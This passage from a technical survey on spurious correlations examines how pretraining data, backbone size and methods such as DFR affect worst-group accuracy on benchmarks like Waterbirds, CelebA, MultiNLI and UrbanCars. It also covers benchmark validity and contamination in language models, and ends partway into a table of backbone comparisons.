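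Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's average accuracy levelled off after three to five passes through MultiNLI, but its accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment kept rising until about the tenth. With this longer fine-tuning, BERT-Base scored almost 9 points higher on HANS than the 53.8% reported in earlier work. Stopping when average accuracy levels off can therefore understate how well a backbone can do on rare examples.

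These results may be compatible with those on Waterbirds, despite the apparent conflict. There, a backbone that had never trained on the rare groups did badly with its own last layer but well after DFR refit that layer on balanced data. Tu and colleagues didn't refit the last layer this way, so their networks may also have kept features that could separate the HANS pairs. They also studied overlap rather than negation, and nobody has shown that DeBERTa's lead on MultiNLI's rare groups comes from learning more from the 3,513 training pairs in those groups.

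### RoBERTa on the two benchmarks

A stronger backbone helps on MultiNLI but not on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base on both datasets with ERM and used the 16-group scoring for CivilComments.

| Worst group, ERM | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| CivilComments | 59.0% | 55.7% |

RoBERTa's nine-point lead on MultiNLI is imprecise. The hardest group in the test set has only 87 pairs, so nine points is about eight pairs, and the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points. But the direction agrees with the DeBERTa results. On CivilComments, RoBERTa scored 3.3 points lower than BERT. That difference is no larger than the gap between this BERT score and the 55.6% from Kirichenko and colleagues, so it is weak evidence that RoBERTa is worse, but it does suggest that RoBERTa's extra pretraining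 text brought no large gain.

DFR raised the CivilComments scores to about 72% for both backbones. As with CelebA, the method mattered more than the backbone. The classes are also imbalanced in both datasets, and only 11% of the CivilComments training comments are toxic. On the coarse version, Izmailov and colleagues reached 78.9% with class balancing and early stopping, as high as ERM with DFR. Much of the low ERM score there may therefore reflect the rarity of toxic comments rather than the identity cue.

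Ravuru and Srivastava built the balanced data for DFR using surface patterns proposed by a language model instead of human group labels. On MultiNLI, this version of DFR lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. They suggest that retraining only the last layer can't fix patterns spread over three classes. That can't be true in general, since DFR with the usual groups and held-out data raised BERT's score in both earlier papers. The drop may be partly because their balanced data came from the training set, which the network had already fitted.

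They also tested which surface patterns each network relied on. They used a language model to edit sentence pairs, removing a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT relied on nine of ten MultiNLI patterns and RoBERTa on six. The three patterns that affected only BERT all paired negative or absolute words with the contradiction label, but each of those tests had fewer than 80 edited pairs. RoBERTa still relied on a plain negation word in the second sentence, the cue that defines MultiNLI's groups.

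### Current language models and contamination

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on MultiNLI using instructions, without fine-tuning. OLMo 3 32B averaged 89.3%, Qwen3.8-27B 88.9% and GPT-4o 81.5%, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base. The paper doesn't report worst-group accuracy, so it's unclear from these scores whether the newer models beat DeBERTa on the rare groups.

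It does test whether the models use superficial cues. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, not far below BERT trained from random weights. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then removed all nouns from the sentences and calculated how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{without nouns}}-c}{s_{\text{original}}-c}$$

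Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. For systems that answer directly, including the fine-tuned RoBERTa, $R$ was 36 to 72 on MultiNLI but 14 to 29 on ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had about the same $R$ on both datasets, but this result comes from one model and 400 examples per task.

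A model could also answer correctly without the nouns because it had memorised the example. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, distinguishes three cases of this contamination: the question appears in the training data with its answer in the benchmark's format, with its answer in ordinary prose, or with no answer. In the first two cases, a model can retrieve the answer instead of working it out.

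Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that 21% of MultiNLI's first sentences appear in a public pretraining corpus for the OLMo models, but only 1% to 4% of the longer second sentences in MultiNLI and ANLI do. Models were no more robust on examples whose first sentence was in the corpus than on the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

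Their best evidence against memorisation comes from new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, with 168 written in MultiNLI's style and 148 written without its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs remained, and so no negation words, all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without the cues. So the models respond to MultiNLI's cues even in examples they can't have memorised. They don't depend on those cues, since their accuracy was 93% to 98% on the intact pairs without them, though these pairs were easier than MultiNLI and most had been checked by a single volunteer.

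Contamination could still raise scores on MultiNLI itself. The corpus search covered the pretraining data of OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and the training data of the hosted models is not public. The search could also find only exact copies, so it would have missed a reformatted copy of the benchmark with its labels, the kind most likely to help a model.

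## Biases that stronger pretraining leaves in place

On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a backbone with better pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy about as much as a robustness method. Better pretraining helps less with other misleading cues. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models trained on images and their captions. The larger models recognised objects better but did no better on the worst group of a dataset with two misleading cues.

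### Zero-shot classification and UrbanCars

An image-text model such as CLIP has an image encoder $\phi_I$, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Pretraining on captioned pictures from the web moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption.

The model can then classify pictures without any training on the task, which is known as zero-shot classification. The researcher writes a sentence $t_c$ for each class $c$, and the model picks the class whose sentence points most nearly in the same direction as the picture:

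$$f(x)=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

For CelebA, Sarridis and colleagues described one class with sentences about people with blonde, golden or platinum blonde hair, and the other with sentences about people with hair colors such as black, brown, red or grey. The models never train on CelebA, so the scarcity of blond men in its training set can't affect them. If a model does worse on blond men, the cause must lie in its pretraining or in the wording of the sentences.

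The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars, and each image has two misleading cues, the background and an additional object. The sentences describe urban cars as compact cars, sports cars and sedans, and country cars as trucks, jeeps and pickups. The background is a city or country scene, and the object is something such as a traffic light or a cow. Combining the two classes with two kinds of background and two kinds of object gives $2\times2\times2=8$ groups. Random guessing gets 50% in every group, while a classifier that follows only the background, or only the object, gets 0% in its worst group.

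### Model size and worst-group accuracy

The 194 models come from OpenCLIP, a public collection, and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their pretraining sets contain 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The table gives rank correlations across all the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
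| Size of pretraining set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. A SigLIP model with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while a MetaCLIP 2 model with 83.0% on ImageNet reached only 31.2%.

Larger models are often pretrained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. They found 11 series of such models, which give 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group. The table shows three of the series, with sizes increasing from left to right.

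| Series | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION-2B, four sizes | 75.2, 77.9, 77.5, 80.1 | 83.3, 84.4, 78.9, 87.6 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIPA on DataComp-1B, three sizes | 79.6, 81.5, 82.7 | 87.1, 84.1, 85.6 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP 2 on WebLI-10B, three sizes | 79.3, 82.3, 84.5 | 86.7, 85.5, 85.9 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |

The 4.2-point average decline on UrbanCars is weak evidence that larger models do worse. The 26 differences have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the average is within one standard error of zero even if all the pairs were independent. The decline also comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, where the "large" model scored 10 to 48 points below the "base" model in all five series. The 17 pairs from other families average a gain of 1.5 points. It is safer to conclude that size has no reliable effect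 on this score.

These swings are too large to be sampling noise. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 images per group and a standard error of roughly 3 points. The drop from 82.4% to 34.4% could mean that the larger model relies more on the scenery, but it could also come from a poorly placed boundary between the classes, since zero-shot classification has no training step that sets one. If the sentences about trucks and jeeps happen to lie slightly closer to pictures of cars in general, the model will call too many cars country cars, and urban cars will score badly on any background. The worst-group scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

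The wording of the sentences affects the result. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 general-purpose sentence templates instead of their own, the correlation between parameters and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. With 194 models, a correlation of 0.19 would ordinarily be statistically significant, but it is still weak.

Sarridis and colleagues also grouped the UrbanCars images by which cues mislead. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when only the background misled, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between pretraining set size and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 across these groups. They infer that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. They attribute the contrast between CelebA and UrbanCars to the number of misleading cues. However,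 a misleading object alone roughly halves the correlation with model size, while a misleading background hardly changes it, so the kind of cue seems to matter too. The two datasets also differ in many other ways.

The best zero-shot model reached 89.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and the original CLIP ViT-B/32 reached 75.8%, while no backbone in the sweep by Izmailov and colleagues exceeded 51% with ERM. Ordinary training on CelebA therefore seems to make an image-text model worse on blond men. This is probably partly because ERM learns how rare blond hair is in the training set, while a zero-shot classifier isn't trained on that set.

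### Poor extrapolation and dataset bias

Why would a strong starting point fail to protect a model during fine-tuning? Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose that pretraining helps with inputs unlike the training data but doesn't correct a bias within that data. They distinguish two kinds of change between training and use:

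- In an in-support shift, every input that the model meets could reasonably have come from the training distribution, although perhaps rarely. For example, most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs outdoors, and the test photographs reverse this.
- In an out-of-support shift, some inputs could not have come from the training distribution, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to classify photographs taken at night.

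Their argument starts from a linear classifier with weights $w$, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

1. Suppose the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ of the possible inputs, because some kinds of variation never occur in the training data.
2. The gradient for an example is a multiple of its input $x$, so every update lies in $W$. The part of the initial weights at right angles to $W$ never changes.
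3. Within $W$, the loss has a single lowest point, $w^*$, which gradient descent reaches from any starting weights.
4. The final weights are therefore

$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

For a test input inside $W$, the second term is zero, so the pretrained and random starting points give the same prediction. The starting weights affect the prediction only when the input is outside $W$.

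The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, but it has none when a model can separate the classes perfectly, as large networks usually can on these benchmarks. The proof also treats the inputs as fixed, whereas pretraining a real network changes the features that the last layer receives.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on real networks. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary test data:

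$$\text{ER}(M)=\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M)-\widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{shift}}(M)$$

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's out-of-distribution accuracy and the value expected from its in-distribution accuracy. The expected value comes from a trend line through models trained from scratch. A pretrained model that improves on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data but stays on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

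In one experiment, half of the ImageNet training images had a tint specific to their class and the rest had random tints. All test images had random tints, which also appeared in training, so this was an in-support shift. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and another pretrained transformer had almost no effective robustness to it, and none to a second in-support shift that changed how common the classes were. The same networks had high effective robustness when only the test images were tinted, and when the test images were upside down.

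Results on existing test sets support the same conclusion, but less clearly. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set that closely resembles ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained models beat the trend line by more than 1.8 points. Some of the same models gained much more on sketches of ImageNet's categories. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided these sketches into those that could pass for ImageNet images and those that could not. Pretraining helped mainly with the second group, but the first had only 162 images, compared with 50,727 in the second.

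### Fine-tuning on 64 portraits

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, a small, unbiased fine-tuning set might be better than a large, biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA's hair-colour task.

They took portraits of women and used an image-editing model to turn blond hair brown or black and other hair blond. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so each portrait and its edited copy differed in little besides hair color. A training set of 64 images had 32 originals and 32 copies. It contained no men, so gender could not predict the label.

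The pretrained network was a CLIP ViT-B/32 that started out as a zero-shot classifier. The trend line comes from 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on random subsets of CelebA, ranging from 5% of the dataset to all of it.

CLIP had very little effective robustness when fine-tuned on all of CelebA. When it was fine-tuned on only the 64 edited images, its average accuracy was high, and so was its worst-group accuracy relative to the trend. Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also well above the trend line, but their average accuracy was much lower, even with many more images. CLIP also transferred what it learned from women to men better than these networks did, as the theory predicts for an unfamiliar kind of input. A simpler set of unedited images of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less well than the edited pairs.

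The experiment shows that the biased dataset was the problem, but it probably overstates how much the network learned from 64 images. All of them fit in one batch, so the 16 passes amounted to 16 small updates. The network may have stayed close to the zero-shot classifier it started as, which can already do well on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found in the same paper that such a network keeps its robustness when the fine-tuning settings barely change it. Their comparison on hair colour doesn't include the zero-shot classifier, so it's unclear how much the edited images contributed.

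### Testing the distinction on Waterbirds

Waterbirds looks like a counterexample. Its training set includes waterbirds on land, so the test is an in-support shift, yet Kirichenko and colleagues found that pretraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from about 7% to 75%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test Waterbirds, but their results suggest some explanations.

Part of the answer is that effective robustness excludes any gain that accompanies higher accuracy on ordinary data, and pretraining also raised in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.0% to 98.1%. The two rare groups make up 5% of that score, so a network with 98.1% accuracy must classify at least 62% of the images in those groups combined correctly. Some of the gain on rare groups therefore necessarily comes with the gain in overall accuracy. How much of the gain on rare groups would count as effective robustness is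 unknown, because no network trained from scratch on Waterbirds comes near 98%.

The number of counterexamples also matters. In the tint experiment, effective robustness was close to zero at most correlation strengths but rose when 90% of the training images had their class's colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such a shift is close to an out-of-support one, and that pretraining helps a network generalise from the few counterexamples. They explain Tu and colleagues' results for language models the same way.

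ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so a 90% correlation leaves about 130 exceptions in each class, and a 50% correlation leaves about 640. Waterbirds has 56 images of waterbirds on land, and CelebA has 1,387 of blond men. Pretraining helped when there were 56 or 130 exceptions and made little difference when there were 640 or 1,387. The tasks are too different to infer a threshold from these counts, but the results suggest that the number of exceptions matters more than their proportion, because blond men are a smaller share of CelebA than waterbirds on land are of Waterbirds.

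Neither explanation covers all of the gain, because ImageNet weights also helped a lot on the balanced Waterbirds images, which had no bias to correct and no unfamiliar kind of input. Calling this extrapolation because every test bird is new would make the distinction too broad to predict much.

The rule of thumb works better when a network can learn the core feature from the training data alone, as it can on CelebA. Pretraining helps little there and DFR helps a lot, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues would expect for a dataset bias.

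They also expected pretraining and DFR to correct different errors, and tested this on the satellite photographs, where the test images come from later years and some regions are rare. A pretrained CLIP ResNet-50 and DFR each improved on networks trained from scratch, and combining them worked better than either alone. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. But on Waterbirds, their gains overlapped.

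### Biases that come from pretraining

A pretrained network can also keep biases that the fine-tuning data lacks. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain this in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* with the same property of gradient descent. If a direction in the input space doesn't occur in the fine-tuning data, gradient descent doesn't change the weights along it, whether they encode something useful or a bias.

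They tested this with portraits from CelebA, using age as the label and gender as the misleading cue. The experiment had two stages.

First, they trained ResNet-18s to tell young faces from old ones. One network's training set linked age to gender and the other's did not.

| First training set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
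| Unbiased | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Salman and colleagues then trained each network further on 10,000 other portraits, half of young people and half of old people. This second set had three versions: only women, 80% women, and equal numbers of men and women. In all three, age had no link to gender. They either retrained only the last layer or fine-tuned the whole network, and compared accuracy on men and women within each age class.

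After the first stage, the biased network tended to label men old and women young. It still did so after further training on women alone, whose portraits gave it no reason to change how it treated men. Adding men did not remove the bias either. With every version of the second set, and with both ways of training, the network that had started from biased data was more sensitive to gender than the one that had started from unbiased data. (The main text describes one of the plotted results as coming from equal numbers of men and women, while the appendix identifies it as the set with 80% women.)

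The comparison with the unbiased network is important because the mix of men and women in the second set also affected how both networks treated gender. Retraining the last layer on balanced data, as DFR does, can greatly reduce a bias, but this result shows that some of it can remain in the features.

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, so that pretrained networks would associate the square with dogs. The networks remained sensitive to the square on other tasks. When it appeared equally often in every class of the new dataset, fine-tuning the whole network removed the effect, but retraining only the last layer did not. With full fine-tuning, the square affected the ResNet-18 more than the other architectures they tried.

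Networks also pick up biases from ordinary ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate a round yellow shape with that class. Salman and colleagues placed such a shape on the test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Networks that started from ImageNet weights shifted their predictions heavily towards particular classes, while networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were hardly affected.

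An ImageNet backbone could bias Waterbirds results in the same way, for example if most of the gulls in its pretraining photographs were near water. None of these experiments tested that. The high DFR scores on frozen ImageNet features suggest that retraining the last layer on balanced data can correct most of any such bias, but a linear classifier trained without balancing might not.

### Which pretraining data help

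Better pretraining data might improve robustness more reliably than extra parameters do. The most controlled evidence comes from Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They varied one property of the pretraining data at a time, then fine-tuned networks on iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The task is to recognise 182 animal species, and the score weights every species equally, however rare. The harder of the two test sets comes from cameras that took none of the training photographs. Robustness again means doing better than the trend for networks trained from scratch.

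The amount of data mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 ImageNet images, about a fifth of the number in iWildCam's training set, made networks much more robust, and more images helped further. With 5,000 images, the networks were about as robust as those trained from scratch.

The number of pretraining labels mattered less. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly, and even five very broad classes were clearly better than no pretraining. Other properties had little or no effect:

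- Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects gave the same robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, though the animal classes gave slightly higher scores overall.
- With the total fixed at 60,000 images, it made no difference whether they came from more classes or whether each class had more images.
- Using a third as many subtypes within each broad class, with more images of each, made no difference.

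Pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped much less than pretraining on the same number of photographs. Realistic images generated by Stable Diffusion helped as much as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly less at about a million.

The result for animals need not conflict with the view that Waterbirds scores depend on birds in the pretraining data, because the two findings concern different quantities. Effective robustness excludes the general improvement in accuracy that familiar classes can bring, while Waterbirds scores may mainly reflect that improvement. The new camera locations in iWildCam also bring unfamiliar backgrounds, so it is closer to an out-of-support shift, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to help.

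More pretraining data also stopped helping at some point. CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that some datasets, including one of satellite photographs, don't show the robustness gain they saw on iWildCam.

A larger pretraining set can even be a disadvantage after fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, used eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and objects in unusual positions. They fine-tuned a network on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for every variant. With $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ for the accuracy on variant $j$ before fine-tuning and $A_i^{(j)}$ for the accuracy after fine-tuning on variant $i$, the change in robustness is

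$$RI_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\Big)$$

Before fine-tuning, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, was among the best on almost every variant. On sketches, for example, it scored 55.4%, compared with 28.0% for a network pretrained only on ImageNet. But after fine-tuning on a small dataset, it could be less robust than networks pretrained on smaller datasets.

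Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained model is not always the best one to fine-tune, though its features are not necessarily worse. The LAION-2B network did best when only its last layer was retrained, which suggests that fine-tuning the other layers damaged good features. Their main runs also used one learning rate for every network, which may have suited some better than others. These experiments did not measure worst-group accuracy, but fine-tuning on a small dataset such as Waterbirds could have a similar effect on a strong backbone.

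Sarridis and colleagues also found cases where more or cleaner pretraining data went with higher zero-shot worst-group accuracy. The table gives averages over the models trained on each dataset. CommonPool is unfiltered web data, and DataComp is a filtered version of it.

| Pretraining set | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million pairs | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
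| CommonPool, 128 million pairs | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool, 1 billion pairs | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion pairs | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

On CelebA, filtering a billion pairs goes with a gain of 28 points, about as much as using 12.8 times as many unfiltered pairs. On UrbanCars, neither filtering nor adding more pairs improves on the result from the first billion. The models also differ between rows, so these gains don't come only from the data. The smallest datasets produce models that can barely recognise objects, which probably accounts for part of the overall correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy.

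Sarridis and colleagues credit curation with gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars. That figure is the gap between the average for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset (78.7%), and the average for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered (54.1%). But the two averages cover different networks. The CommonCrawl average is low mainly because its larger models scored between 27% and 56%, while its two base-size models scored about 70%.

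Comparing networks of the same design gives a better estimate of the effect of pretraining set size. Among base-size CLIP models with 32-pixel patches, those pretrained on about 400 million image-text pairs scored between 29.6% and 54.4% on UrbanCars, while those pretrained on 1 to 2.5 billion scored between 66.0% and 70.4%. With 16-pixel patches, the two ranges overlapped. On CelebA, larger pretraining sets did not consistently improve scores with either patch size.

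The largest difference is among "huge" CLIP models with 14-pixel patches. On UrbanCars, the model scored 26.8% after pretraining with CommonCrawl-2.5B, 48.8% with LAION-2B and 84.8% with DFN-5B. On CelebA, the scores were 79.2%, 84.4% and 87.0%, in the same order. DFN-5B, with about five billion pairs, is both larger and more heavily filtered than the other two datasets, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from filtering.

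Only six of the 194 models ranked in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. They include that DFN-5B model and the largest CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, but also a base-size SigLIP 2 model, which scored 87.2% on CelebA and 83.2% on UrbanCars.

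## Method rankings obtained with a single backbone

The choice of pretrained network can change a worst-group score by tens of points, yet most rankings of robustness methods use only one network. SubpopBench, one of the broadest rankings, compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, and Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models for it. Most of its image models start from a pretrained ResNet-50, and most of its text models from BERT.

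### SubpopBench

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues try 16 random combinations of settings, then retrain with the best one using three random seeds. They run the comparison with group labels available for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. When group labels are unavailable, methods that need them treat each class as a group.

The table lists worst-group accuracies for some of the methods. Reweighting scales the loss so that every group counts equally. MMD trains the network to produce features with similar distributions across groups, and LISA trains on blends of two images.

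| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| JTT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 48.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 68.3% |
| MMD | 83.9% | – | 24.4% | – |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 71.9% | 89.7% | 69.6% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 77.5% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 73.7% |

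DFR scores highest on both Waterbirds and CelebA when group labels are available. Without them, it loses only 2 points on Waterbirds, where balancing the validation set's classes also balances its groups, but 17 points on CelebA. LISA without group labels scores exactly the same as Mixup, so the benchmark's 20 methods are not always distinct procedures.

Equal budgets don't guarantee that every method is well tuned. Group DRO reaches only 78.6% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, 12 points below the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues got from the same backbone in 2019. SubpopBench's search covers learning rate, batch size and one setting specific to group DRO, but not the weight decay or the adjustment for group size, both of which Sagawa and colleagues had tuned. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

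The rule for selecting a model also affects the scores. Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an oracle that selects the model with the best worst-group test accuracy. Relative to the oracle, selecting by average validation accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by 18.6 points on CelebA and 7.2 on Waterbirds. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, reduced it by 5.0 and 0.8 points. The published scores with full group labels come from the oracle, so they are upper estimates.

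### Three tests of a benchmark

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) began by observing that method rankings differ across SubpopBench's datasets. DFR ranks first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a dataset with 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass or water. They proposed three tests that a benchmark should pass before anyone uses it to compare methods.

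- ERM must fail on some groups. The measure is the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
- Methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- Similar benchmarks must agree on the methods. This requires a measure of similarity, for which they introduced a statistic called $K$.

$K$ compares two models with the same architecture and pretraining. ERM training produces $M_{\text{ERM}}$, and the reweighted loss produces $M_{\text{RW}}$. With $X$ and $Y$ for the test images and labels of the worst group (WG),

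$$K=\log\frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}$$

A high $K$ means that penalising the spurious feature makes the model much better at predicting the worst group's labels. The reported values are probably per-example averages, since they are so small. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the reweighted model assigns the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the ERM model does on Waterbirds ($K=1.32$) and about 11 times on CelebA ($K=2.39$).

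For the third test, Bell and colleagues calculated the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the methods' scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$, then fitted a line for each benchmark:

$$r_{ij}\approx a_i-s_i\,\lvert K_i-K_j\rvert$$

A large slope $s_i$ means that benchmark $i$ agrees most with benchmarks of similar $K$.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM, spread across groups | Spread across methods | Slope $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
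| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – |

Citybirds is Bell and colleagues' version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays in which the groups depend on the patient's race and gender, and ImageNetBG evaluates classifiers on images with swapped backgrounds. Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests, ImageNetBG fails all three, and MultiNLI fails the third.

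The small spread across methods on ImageNetBG is partly a result of how the methods work without group labels. The dataset has no group labels and its classes are equally common, so reweighting does nothing there and scores the same as ERM in SubpopBench's tables (81.0%).

The case against MultiNLI is weak because it depends on comparing values of $K$ from different networks. Bell and colleagues computed $K$ with BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images, and warn that such values aren't comparable. But they had only two text benchmarks, so the slope for MultiNLI must come largely from comparisons with image benchmarks.

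The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ also depends on the available labels. NICO++ has up to 360 groups, some with no training images. DFR scores highest on NICO++ (38.0%) when it balances only the 60 classes, but its lead over ERM (35.0%) is within the variation between seeds. Many scores on this dataset are simple fractions such as 33.3%, 40% or 50%, which suggests that the worst groups contain very few test images. A negative $K$ could mean that the spurious correlation is weak, but it could also mean that reweighting works badly with so many small groups.

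Much of the disagreement between method scores on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from one method, MMD. Across the 19 methods in SubpopBench's tables with full group labels, the correlation between worst-group scores on the two datasets is 0.38. Without MMD, which ranks fifth on Waterbirds and last on CelebA, the correlation is 0.70.

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset compute its $K$, find the benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. On eight datasets, they compared this rule with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. Their rule gave the best or equal best result on five, but the gains were small, at 0.2 points over the next-best choice on CelebA and 1.1 on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs, it did 7.7 points worse than choosing by the average over valid benchmarks.

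CelebA passes Bell and colleagues' statistical tests, but they think researchers should not use it for benchmarking because its gender labels are binary and come from annotators' perceptions.

### Validity with a different backbone

$K$ would probably change with the backbone, but this is an inference, because Bell and colleagues did not try a second image backbone. They call $K$ model-dependent, and found it stable under other learning rates and batch sizes, and when they replaced reweighting with group DRO.

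In their experiments, adding noise to the birds in Waterbirds raised $K$ because the core feature became harder to use. This suggests that a backbone with better bird features should lower $K$ by making the core feature easier to use. A different backbone could also change which benchmarks count as similar, and therefore which method the rule recommends.

Waterbirds could also fail the first test with a strong backbone, so a benchmark that is valid for comparing methods on one backbone can be nearly useless on another. The plain linear classifier on the largest DINOv2 network reached 92.8% on its worst group. All four groups must therefore score between 92.8% and 100%, which limits the standard deviation across them to about 4 points, compared with 12.65 for the ResNet-50.

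None of the three tests checks where a network learned its core features. Waterbirds ties for the highest slope in the table, although a frozen ImageNet network already has most of the bird features the task needs. Waterbirds can still be useful for comparing how well methods suppress the background, which is closer to what Bell and colleagues set out to measure.

### Rankings on several backbones

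An appendix by Yang and colleagues provides a direct check on whether rankings hold across backbones. They ran ERM, JTT and DFR on 11 image backbones with different pretraining (five ResNet-50s and six ViT-B transformers). The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for models selected with group labels.

| Backbone | Pretraining | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
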